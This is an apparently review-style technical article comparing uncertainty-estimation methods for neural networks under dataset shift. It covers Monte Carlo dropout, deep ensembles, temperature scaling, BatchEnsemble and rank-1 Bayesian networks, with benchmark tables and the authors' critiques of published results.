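Before 2019, researchers mostly tested uncertainty methods on new examples from the training distribution or on inputs from entirely different datasets. Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison under gradually increasing shift, with seven methods and six tasks, and later studies still follow their protocol. The benchmark predates most of the methods that share weights between ensemble members, so dropout was the main single-network alternative to an ensemble that it tested.

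The benchmark compared a baseline of one ordinary network with six other methods. Three were temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The fourth was stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a mean and a variance for each weight and draws new weights for every forward pass. The other two applied either dropout or SVI to the last layer only.

| Task | Network | Shift | Inputs from unknown classes |
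|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | Rotating the digits or moving them sideways | Images of letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at five levels | House numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same 80 corruptions | None |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | LSTM, a network for sequences | None with known labels | Posts from ten other groups; unrelated sentences |
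| Criteo (ad clicks) | Three hidden layers | Random replacement of categorical values | None |
| Genomic sequences | Convolutional network | None with known labels | 60 unseen classes of bacteria |

The Criteo data contain 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the network predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. To simulate increasing shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one with progressively higher probability. This roughly imitates an online service in which categories appear and disappear.

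The researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate on held-out data from the training distribution, except on ImageNet, where they did no tuning. They averaged dropout's predictions over 128 passes per input on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, 300 on MNIST and five on the newsgroups, compared with ten passes for the ensemble.

### Calibration as corruption grows

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues computed the ECE on each corrupted version of the test set and reported the quartiles. A quarter of the corrupted test sets gave a worse ECE than the 75th percentile. They computed the quartiles separately for each method, so the 75th percentile may come from different corruptions for different methods.

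| ECE | CIFAR-10, 25th percentile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, 25th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
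| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Dropout is only a partial substitute for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, its ECE is slightly lower than the ensemble's at the median (0.034 against 0.037) and at the 25th percentile. This may be because averaging well-calibrated networks can make an ensemble underconfident on mild corruptions. Between the median and the 75th percentile, however, dropout's ECE grows fivefold and the ensemble's threefold. On ImageNet, dropout's error at the 75th percentile is twice the ensemble's.

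Dropout is therefore about as well calibrated as an ensemble under mild shift but worse calibrated under severe shift, where calibration matters most. At the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10, it is barely better calibrated than a single network with a fitted temperature (0.174 against 0.180), even though it needs 128 times as much computation per prediction.

The ensemble's calibration also gets worse. Its ECE of 0.110 at the 75th percentile on CIFAR-10 is three times its median. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports an ECE above 16% for ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-100-C. The paper's proposed single-network method stayed near 5–6%, so one network can be better calibrated than an ensemble.

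Dropout and the ensemble differ in Brier score even where their ECEs agree. On CIFAR-10, the median Brier score is 0.425 for one network, 0.349 for dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble, and the ensemble beats dropout by at least 0.05 at all three quartiles. Some of that difference may come from better resolution rather than better calibration.

On ImageNet, dropout has a worse Brier score than a single network at every quartile, with a median of 0.754 against 0.733. Its probabilities are better calibrated but less informative. Temperature scaling has a median of 0.726, so these scores contradict Ovadia and colleagues' own statement that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling". The lack of tuning on ImageNet may have contributed to dropout's poor scores. Training with dropout can also reduce accuracy. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) found that this loss seriously harmed Monte Carlo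 dropout in an image segmentation task.

The appendix table of NLL on CIFAR-10 appears to have its 25th and 75th percentile labels reversed. For a single network, it lists 2.356 as the 25th percentile and 0.578 as the 75th, although a higher percentile cannot have a lower value. The corresponding ImageNet and Criteo figures rise as they should. The medians are unaffected, at 1.120 for a single network, 0.771 for dropout and 0.653 for the ensemble. With the labels corrected, the 75th percentile is 1.684 for dropout and 1.685 for temperature scaling, so the two are again level under severe shift.

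### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

Suppose a two-class network predicts with 0.95 confidence but is right only 81% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.81, which matches its accuracy. If blurring the images then cuts accuracy to 60% but leaves the logits unchanged, the scaled network is overconfident by 0.21. Without scaling, it would be overconfident by 0.35, so the correction still helps but is much too small.

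On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the ECE at every quartile, but the remaining error grew from 0.022 to 0.180. On the newsgroup data, it did not noticeably raise the network's uncertainty about posts from unfamiliar groups.

On Criteo, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and also worsened the Brier score. This can happen when a network is slightly underconfident on held-out data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which sharpens the predictions and adds to any overconfidence under shift.

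Later studies confirmed the weakness. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that temperature scaling often helps on CIFAR-100-C but degrades substantially under severe corruption, especially noise. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested satellite image classifiers under simulated cloud. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, scaling with a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE at medium severity, from 0.400 to 0.403.

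How well temperature scaling works under shift depends partly on the held-out data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, added a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the data used to fit the temperature. This made single networks better calibrated under shift but sometimes worsened their calibration on familiar images. It did not help ensembles, which were still among the most effective methods in the study.

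### Ad clicks, digits and text

Criteo is the main exception to the ensemble's lead. Dropout had a median ECE of 0.085 there, compared with 0.100 for the ensemble. At the 75th percentile, dropout's ECE was 0.116 and the ensemble's was 0.141. The ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's. The ensemble had a better median Brier score than dropout (0.366 against 0.373), but dropout scored better once random values had replaced more than about 60% of the categorical values.

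Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts and found that the ensemble's resolution fell fastest as the shift increased. That is, its ability to distinguish usefully between users declined faster than dropout's. One possible reason is that dropout trains a network to work with missing units. The network may then depend less on any one feature, and so lose less when a feature's value becomes meaningless, as happens in this shift. The benchmark did not test this explanation.

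SVI failed on Criteo, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an NLL of 7.479 at every quartile, regardless of how many values were random. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a model that ignored its input and always predicted no click with near certainty would score roughly the same.

On MNIST, SVI was the best method under shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. Most of the other methods were highly confident even when the input was a letter. SVI also did well on CIFAR-10, where its Brier score at the 75th percentile was better than dropout's (0.604 against 0.633), but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on larger datasets and on the newsgroup network. They warn that the ranking on MNIST does not predict the ranking elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about any method tested mostly on small images of digits.

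The ensemble was clearly best on the newsgroup and genomic data, where the researchers mixed familiar inputs with inputs from unknown classes and checked how often confident predictions were right. But on the genomic mixture, fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct, so even the best method was not safe to rely on.

### Dropout in the last layer only

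Applying dropout only before the last layer, which takes less compute than full dropout, did not improve calibration on CIFAR-10. Its median ECE was 0.136, against 0.127 for a single network. Its median Brier score was slightly better (0.416 against 0.425), but drawing more samples made little difference. On the newsgroup data, it matched full dropout on familiar posts and was less uncertain on unfamiliar ones.

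Ovadia and colleagues state that last-layer dropout did worse than a single network on the shifted image datasets, but in their ImageNet results its median ECE was 0.071, against 0.102 for the single network. Temperature scaling achieved almost exactly the same improvement. Last-layer dropout can apparently correct some general overconfidence, as a fitted temperature does, without responding much to shift.

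Last-layer dropout will miss a corrupted image if its features look normal. Classifiers learn to ignore details that don't matter for their task, which can make the features of unfamiliar inputs indistinguishable from those of training data. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) discusses this problem as feature collapse. Full dropout is more likely to detect such an input because its masks also disturb the computation of the features.

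*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes two conditions that together make a network's uncertainty reflect distance from the training data. The hidden layers must keep unlike inputs apart, and the output layer must become less certain as features move away from those of the training examples. Ordinary last-layer dropout guarantees neither. Its variance depends on the size of each feature's contribution to the output, not on whether the network has seen similar features before. A Bayesian linear layer for regression has, up to a constant factor, the variance

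Var ∝ h(x)ᵀ (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ h(x)

where h(x) is the feature vector of the new input, the rows of H are the feature vectors of the training examples, and λ is a constant that the prior determines. The variance is large when h(x) points in a direction that is rare in the training data. Such a layer can notice unfamiliar features, though it too is helpless if the features of a corrupted image look normal.

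Lehmann and colleagues found some evidence that encoders whose features barely change under corruption tend to be overconfident. They compared the features of clean and corrupted satellite images using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images scored about 0.82, and those pretrained on everyday photographs scored about 0.61. The satellite and aerial group also made confident errors on strongly altered inputs more than twice as often (14% of test images against 6%). These are correlations among only 15 encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident. In the same study, ensembles that differed only in their last layer helped partially under medium cloud, but they worsened calibration under the heaviest cloud for at least one encoder.

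Other researchers are more optimistic about the last layer. In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) trained a network and fitted several kinds of ensemble, including one based on dropout, to its saved last-layer features. They saw "limited value in adding multiple uncertainty layers". But Gillis and Trappenberg read the study as showing that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout. Brosse and colleagues measured how well uncertainty ranks errors and OOD inputs, which doesn't establish calibration under shift.

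*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) presents the stronger challenge. They replaced trained networks with linear approximations and compared Bayesian uncertainty over all the weights with uncertainty over the last layer alone. The two performed equally well on regression, classification and language tasks, and last-layer uncertainty often rivalled deep ensembles. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. If they are right, the poor CIFAR-10 result may be due more to dropout than to using only the last layer, since dropout's variance behaves very differently from a Bayesian last layer's.

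### Network size and number of samples

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout, to check whether the ensemble did better only because it had ten times as many weights. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so the researchers concluded that capacity alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

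This was reasonable evidence in 2019, but it isn't conclusive. Doubling the filters gives most layers about four times as many weights, because their inputs and outputs both double, so the wider network was less than half the size of the ensemble. Later studies have also challenged the conclusion.

Adding dropout passes or ensemble members brought little further gain after about five. Dropout's 128 passes were thus far more than it needed, so its shortfall under severe shift must come from what the masked networks have in common. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding from the same year that dropout samples stay close to one function.

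### Independent repetitions

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison in 2026 with a slightly different network, shorter training, and four members or passes per method. They report that their results closely match those of 2019. At the highest corruption severity, the ECE was 0.323 for a single network, 0.251 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble. Dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate (57.8% and 57.5%), so accuracy does not explain why the ensemble was better calibrated than dropout.

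Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, asked the same question about street scenes. They trained networks on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. They criticised the original benchmark for using a fixed ensemble size and testing only classification, so they varied the number of ensemble members and forward passes and included a regression task. They trained 33 networks for regression and 26 for classification, which let them measure how much the results varied between ensembles.

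The regression task was to estimate the distance to every point in a scene from a camera image and a few laser measurements. The network predicted a mean and a variance for each pixel, which give an interval for the true distance. An 80% interval should contain the true distance for 80% of the pixels. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over 100 coverage levels.

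This error fell as Gustafsson and colleagues added ensemble members but rose as they added dropout passes. This suggests that the variance between masks made the intervals less accurate, a problem that more passes cannot correct.

The classification task was to label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The ensemble and dropout both improved with more samples on this task, but the ensemble improved faster. It went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident, while dropout stopped improving when it was still somewhat overconfident. On small artificial problems, the ensemble also came closer than dropout to the predictions of a slow but accurate Bayesian sampling method.

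Gustafsson and colleagues accept that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks, since dropout leaves many choices open. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) tested one of these choices, the position of the dropout layers, in a network that estimates distance from a single image. The results varied significantly with position, but deep ensembles had better uncertainty scores than every dropout variant.

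## BatchEnsemble: one weight matrix with small changes for each member

With dropout, every member is a copy of one trained network with some of its units switched off at random. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) also uses one shared network, but gives each member its own small set of trainable weights. Training can therefore adjust each member separately, which it cannot do with random masks.

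### The construction

Suppose a layer has m inputs and n outputs. Its weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, and the layer turns an input x into φ(Wᵀx), where φ is the activation function, such as ReLU. In BatchEnsemble, all members share W. Member i also has a vector rᵢ with one entry per input and a vector sᵢ with one entry per output, and its own weight matrix is

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrix rᵢ sᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row.

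The computer never has to build Wᵢ. Leaving out the member's index, the kth output before activation is

Σⱼ xⱼ Wⱼₖ rⱼ sₖ = sₖ Σⱼ (rⱼ xⱼ) Wⱼₖ

because sₖ is the same in every term of the sum. The right-hand side scales the inputs by r, applies the shared matrix, and scales the outputs by s.

Take W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]], where each inner bracket is a row, with r = (1, −1), s = (1, 2) and the input x = (1, 1). Building the member's matrix first gives

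r sᵀ = [[1, 2], [−1, −2]]

W ∘ (r sᵀ) = [[2, −2], [−1, −6]]

With this input, each output is the sum of a column, giving (2 − 1, −2 − 6) = (1, −8). The shortcut scales the input to (1, −1), applies W to get (2 − 1, −1 − 3) = (1, −4), and scales this by s to get (1, −8) again. Without scaling, the outputs would be (3, 2).

The shortcut matters because all members can now use the same matrix multiplication. Suppose a second member has r = (1, 1) and s = (−1, 1). The scaled inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) become two rows of one batch, a single multiplication by W gives (1, −4) and (3, 2), and scaling each row by its member's s gives (1, −8) and (−3, 2). For a whole batch, the formula is

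Y = φ(((X ∘ R) W) ∘ S)

where each row of X is an input, and the same rows of R and S hold the vectors of the member that processes it.

The construction restricts how members can differ. In the example, the product of the two diagonal weights divided by the product of the other two is 2 × 3 / (−1 × 1) = −6. The member's matrix gives 2 × (−6) / (−2 × −1), which is also −6. No choice of r and s without zeros can change this ratio, whereas a separately trained network could have any value. (Low-rank adapters, a later technique, add a small matrix to the shared one instead of multiplying by it.)

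### Memory falls, but arithmetic does not

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds 1,024 (512 + 512). Four members need 266,240 weights, compared with 1,048,576 for four separate layers. Members can also have their own biases, which adds 512 parameters per member. For a whole 32-layer ResNet, Wen and colleagues report that four members add 10% more weights.

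The relative saving is smaller in narrow networks, where a matrix has fewer weights for each input and output. Blørstad and colleagues used hidden layers of 32 units to predict incomes from census data. Their ten-member BatchEnsemble had 7,584 weights, 65% more than a single network with 4,610, but far fewer than a ten-member deep ensemble with 46,100.

The arithmetic per prediction still grows with the number of members. Each member multiplies its own scaled input by the shared matrix, so four members perform 4 × 262,144 multiplications in the example layer, the same number as four separate networks, plus a few thousand for the scaling. *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) lists BatchEnsemble among the methods that need several forward passes, typically four to ten. It reports that one pass through a Wide ResNet 28-10, a common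 network for CIFAR images, takes about 10.6 billion operations, so four members need about 42 billion.

Predictions can nevertheless take less time. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. Graphics processors work most efficiently on large batches because small workloads leave part of the processor idle. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) explain in *TabM* that BatchEnsemble is most likely to take less than M times as long as one network when the original workload underuses the hardware. Most of this advantage disappears if one network already keeps the processor busy.

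Wen and colleagues also state that eight dropout passes require eight times as much computation as BatchEnsemble at test time. They count all of BatchEnsemble's members as one pass. Dropout can also process copies of an input together in an enlarged batch, with a different mask for each copy. Eight copies need about twice the arithmetic of four BatchEnsemble members.

### Starting values

Wen and colleagues set each entry of r and s to +1 or −1 at random so that the members start out different. If every member started with vectors of ones and saw the same examples, they would all get the same updates and stay identical. With random signs, each member's initial weights have the same size as the shared weights, but the sign flips wherever the matching entries of r and s have opposite signs. In a large layer, any two members start with opposite signs on about half of their weights, so their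 weight matrices have a cosine similarity near zero. This is also true of separately trained networks, but it does not guarantee different predictions.

The main alternative draws the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1, so the members start closer together. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared the options in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, using four members on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They measured diversity by mutual information.

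| Starting values | Error | NLL | ECE | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 11.0% | 0.440 | 0.058 | 0.007 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 10.2% | 0.363 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Random signs | 7.9% | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble, for comparison | 6.7% | 0.221 | 0.014 | 0.086 |

Random signs gave by far the best BatchEnsemble. Its mutual information was even higher than the deep ensemble's, but its error and NLL were worse, so weaker members probably caused some of that disagreement. Early stopping also ended the Gaussian runs sooner, after 12 to 14 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 40 for random signs. When the members used partly different validation data, the narrower Gaussian trained for 53 epochs and its error fell to 8.2%, close to the 8.1% for random signs, but its ECE was still 0.055, compared with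 0.022 for random signs. This variant is flawed, because with Gaussian starting values, information about one member's validation data seemed to leak to the others through the shared weights.

It is easy to misread which initialisation a paper used. In some widely used code, one setting called "random sign init" controls both the random sign and Gaussian options, and a negative value such as −0.5 means a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fredsgaard and Schmidt point out that one large-scale study described such a value as random sign initialisation. Two papers that report BatchEnsemble results may therefore have tested quite different ensembles.

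Other starting values have had mixed results. Blørstad and colleagues tried making the members' vectors orthogonal and found no benefit over random signs. On 46 tabular datasets, Gorishniy and colleagues got better predictions by randomising only the first scaling vector in the network and starting all the others at 1. Removing the others entirely also worked slightly better than standard BatchEnsemble. Blørstad and colleagues, however, found no reduced version that consistently matched the full method. They used 10 members, while Gorishniy and colleagues used 32 and measured the quality of the predictions but not their calibration.

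### Splitting or repeating the training batch

At test time, every member must process every input, so the user repeats the batch once per member. During training, the batch can be either repeated or split among the members. Wen and colleagues split each batch of 128 images among four members, giving each member 32, which they describe as the minimum for batch normalisation to work on CIFAR. A training step then takes about as much computation as it does for one network, but each member is trained on only a quarter of the images per epoch.

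Wen and colleagues compensated by training for 375 epochs instead of 250. Each member was trained on about 94 epochs' worth of data, while the shared matrix was trained on all 375. This took about 1.5 times as much computation as training one network, compared with four times as much for four separate networks. Splitting also gives the members different images at each step, which they expected would make the members more diverse.

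The other option is to repeat the batch in training too, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes. Every member then learns from every image, and training needs no extra epochs. But each step takes M times the arithmetic, so a full run takes about as much arithmetic as training M separate networks, although it needs much less memory for weights. Wen and colleagues report that splitting a batch four times as large also removes the need for extra steps. This takes the same amount of arithmetic as repeating the batch, since each step processes four times as many images.

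### The results of 2020

Wen and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of filters, which was wide enough to classify every CIFAR-100 training image correctly. They trained BatchEnsemble and dropout for 375 epochs and the single network for 250, so longer training may explain part of the lead both methods had over the single network.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
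|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.31% | 0.033 | 78.32% | 0.093 |
| Dropout | 95.72% | 0.029 | 78.89% | 0.090 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 95.94% | 0.024 | 80.32% | 0.089 |
| Full ensemble, four networks | 96.30% | 0.023 | 81.02% | 0.068 |

On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble achieved about three quarters of the full ensemble's accuracy gain but only about a sixth of its calibration gain. On CIFAR-10, it achieved nearly all of the calibration gain.

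On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble and dropout were about equally accurate at every severity, but BatchEnsemble was better calibrated on average as the corruption became stronger. Dropout was probably a weak competitor in this test. For the accuracy comparison, Wen and colleagues applied it only in an extra layer just before the classifier, and they describe no other dropout network for the corruption test. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that last-layer dropout did not improve calibration on CIFAR-10.

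Adding random dropout masks to the four BatchEnsemble members improved both accuracy and calibration on the corrupted images, and the combination was competitive with the full ensemble. Wen and colleagues used a dropout sample size of eight, which means 8 passes if the samples are divided among the members, or 32 if eight are drawn for each member. The combination therefore saves memory but needs at least twice the full ensemble's arithmetic. The gain is consistent with Fort and colleagues' finding that sampling around each member can improve even a deep ensemble.

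Wen and colleagues also measured diversity as disagreement divided by the error rate. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, BatchEnsemble was more diverse than dropout but less diverse than the full ensemble, and they attribute the gap from the full ensemble to the limits of rank-one changes. With half the data or less, its diversity was similar to the full ensemble's. Dropout's diversity was the same with 100%, 50% and 20% of the data, a failure that Osband and colleagues had predicted. With 10% of the data, BatchEnsemble was 76.75% accurate, compared with 76.77% for the full ensemble, 71.3% for dropout and 69.37% for a single network.

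Their explanation is that a network with little data to fit stays close to its starting weights, so different starting values keep the members different. By the same reasoning, BatchEnsemble should work best in networks that are very large for their training data. The widened ResNet was such a network, so its results may not carry over to smaller networks or larger datasets. Zamyatin and colleagues later found that BatchEnsemble's members can be nearly identical.

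### Rank-1 Bayesian networks

Each BatchEnsemble member has one fixed pair of vectors per layer. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) replaces these vectors with probability distributions. Learning a distribution for every weight, as SVI does, doubles the number of parameters and makes training hard. A rank-1 Bayesian network learns a single value for each entry of W and puts distributions only on r and s, which have thousands of entries instead of millions.

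The training loss for a batch of B examples out of N is

L = −(N/B) Σ_b E[log p(y_b | x_b, W, r, s)] + KL(q(r) || p(r)) + KL(q(s) || p(s)) − log p(W)

The expectation E averages over r and s drawn from the learned distributions q. The two KL terms keep these distributions close to the priors p(r) and p(s). In most of the experiments, the priors are centred on 1, where scaling has no effect. The last term is weight decay on W.

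Each q is a mixture of four components, which act as ensemble members. Each component is either Gaussian or Cauchy, with its own centre and width for every entry. A Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it occasionally produces very large scaling factors. To make a prediction, the user draws r and s from each component, runs the input through the scaled network, and averages the probabilities. BatchEnsemble is the special case in which every component has zero width.

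Dusenberry and colleagues found that maximising the average of the components' separate log-likelihoods worked better on test data than maximising the log-likelihood of their averaged prediction, although the latter gives a tighter bound on the probability of the data. When training uses the averaged prediction, each component's gradient depends on how well the others already fit an example. Averaging the separate log-likelihoods means that every component has to learn every example, as the members of a deep ensemble do.

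More components helped up to eight, but 16 did worse. The researchers repeated each batch once per component and kept the total batch size fixed to save memory, so more components meant fewer new examples per step. They suspect that this caused the decline. Using distributions on both r and s gave better results on corrupted images than using a distribution on either alone, but the difference on ordinary images was small. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) uses the same kind of random scaling to study robustness to corrupted inputs.

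Dusenberry and colleagues compared the disagreement between members, again divided by the error rate, at checkpoints near the end of training. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank-1 networks were more diverse than BatchEnsemble at the same or higher accuracy. The researchers argue that several fixed members can end up in one valley of the loss and compute nearly the same function, while a component with some width can cover the valley by itself. However, random scaling would sometimes make two members disagree even if their centres were identical, so the comparison does not show that the centres are further apart.

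The next table gives averages over 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. The CIFAR tests used a Wide ResNet 28-10, and the ImageNet test used a 50-layer ResNet. The narrow networks have half as many filters per layer, so four of them together have about as many weights as one wide network.

| | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
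|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.1% | 0.153 | 51.3% | 0.239 | 40.5% | 0.105 |
| Dropout | 68.8% | 0.166 | 51.5% | 0.148 | – | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.5% | 0.129 | 54.1% | 0.191 | 41.4% | 0.120 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 76.7% | 0.080 | 53.8% | 0.117 | 42.9% | 0.054 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 80.5% | 0.090 | 57.8% | 0.142 | 42.5% | 0.059 |
| Four narrow networks | 77.2% | 0.089 | 53.7% | 0.111 | – | – |
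| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.087 | 54.1% | 0.138 | 42.1% | 0.050 |

BatchEnsemble performs worse here than in its original paper. It is nearly as accurate as the deep ensemble on both CIFAR sets, but achieves only about a third of the deep ensemble's improvement in calibration on CIFAR-10-C and half on CIFAR-100-C. Dropout is better calibrated than BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100-C but worse on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, BatchEnsemble is worse calibrated than a single network.

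The four narrow networks are an even harder test for BatchEnsemble. Halving the filters cuts the arithmetic of most layers to about a quarter, so all four together need roughly the memory and arithmetic of one wide network. BatchEnsemble needs the same memory but four times the arithmetic. Its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the narrow networks', but its ECE is much higher (0.129 against 0.089 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.191 against 0.111 on CIFAR-100-C). Wen and colleagues had concluded from a similar comparison that BatchEnsemble made better use of a fixed amount of memory, with 80.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 79.09% for four small networks. But they had made their networks smaller by reducing the depth from 32 layers to 14, and they compared only accuracy.

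Under corruption, the ECE of the rank-1 networks is 26% to 39% lower than BatchEnsemble's on the CIFAR sets and 51% to 55% lower on ImageNet-C (0.054 and 0.059 against 0.120). They come close to the deep ensemble or beat it. Dusenberry and colleagues claim that on CIFAR-100 the rank-1 networks also outperform ensembles of the same total size on every measure. This is not true of ECE on CIFAR-100-C, where those ensembles of narrow networks have the lowest value of all. The Cauchy version is the most accurate on both corrupted CIFAR sets, but it draws four samples from each component, so it needs 16 passes per prediction, compared with four for the deep ensemble.

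The Gaussian version draws one sample per component by default. Drawing more samples from the same trained network lowered its ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 0.080 to 0.074 with four samples per component and to 0.070 with 25. The 25-sample setting takes 100 passes in total.

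## The 2026 tests of whether BatchEnsemble members differ

In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble's members were so alike that the method behaved like a single network. Blørstad and colleagues then compared the same methods on tabular data and time series and found that BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble. The studies used different data, networks and starting values for the members' vectors, any of which could explain the disagreement.

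### Near-identical members on images

Zamyatin and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, using four members or dropout passes per method and five random seeds. They repeated each training batch once per member instead of splitting it. BatchEnsemble had less than 1% more weights than one network, but training took 61 minutes, compared with 15 for one network and 75 for the deep ensemble. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the results were:

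| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.545 | 0.327 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 2.357 | 0.400 | 0.008 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.054 | 0.449 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.682 | 0.593 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble improved ECE about an eighth as much as the deep ensemble did, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps the single network's. Dropout improved ECE about three fifths as much as the deep ensemble, with much less training. On house numbers, the OOD test, BatchEnsemble's AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.893 for one network and 0.924 for the deep ensemble. Its mutual information there was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble.

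Even BatchEnsemble's small gain in calibration probably has little to do with averaging. Subtracting the mutual information from the entropy gives the members' average entropy, which is 0.392 for BatchEnsemble and 0.417 for the deep ensemble. A deep ensemble's members should be ordinary single networks, yet the single network in the table has an entropy of only 0.327. The ensemble members were apparently trained differently from the single network, in some way that made them less confident. Averaging could hardly have lowered BatchEnsemble's confidence further, because its mutual information is only 0.008.

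In a second experiment, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on handwritten digits and compared the members directly. They avoided convolutions because BatchEnsemble usually only rescales a convolution's channels, which could mask differences between members. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed in their predictions on ordinary digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weight matrices had a cosine similarity close to 1. The separately trained networks disagreed much more and had dissimilar weights.

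One BatchEnsemble member deviated slightly from the other three on the unfamiliar images. The paper calls this member the "shared base path", but in standard BatchEnsemble every member has its own scaling vectors, so this part of the setup is unclear.

### The measure-zero argument

Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that the rank-one construction itself prevents diversity, and they support this with a short proof. If two members have the matrices W ∘ (r₁s₁ᵀ) and W ∘ (r₂s₂ᵀ), dividing one by the other entry by entry cancels W. What remains is

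(r₁ / r₂)(s₁ / s₂)ᵀ

where the divisions are also entry by entry and no entry is zero. This matrix has rank one, which is why no choice of r and s could change the ratio in the earlier 2 × 2 example.

The next step in the proof is to count parameters. For k members and a layer with m inputs and n outputs, a deep ensemble has kmn free parameters, while BatchEnsemble has only mn + k(m + n). The combinations of k weight matrices that BatchEnsemble can reach therefore have measure zero among all such combinations, so k matrices drawn independently at random would practically never form one of them.

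The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the members must compute similar functions. A set of weights can have measure zero and still contain very different networks, just as points on a line can be arbitrarily far apart. For example, if a ReLU unit has a shared weight of 1, a member with s = 1 computes max(0, x) and a member with s = −1 computes max(0, −x), so the two are never active on the same input.

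In wider networks, members can differ even more. Suppose a hidden layer has 200 units, and one member's vectors are zero for the second hundred while another's are zero for the first hundred. If this holds in every hidden layer, the two members use separate blocks of each shared matrix and have no hidden weights in common. A BatchEnsemble four times as wide as an ordinary network can therefore represent any deep ensemble of four ordinary networks. The network that Wen and colleagues used in 2020 had four times the usual number of filters, so, leaving aside its normalisation layers, it could represent four completely separate networks.

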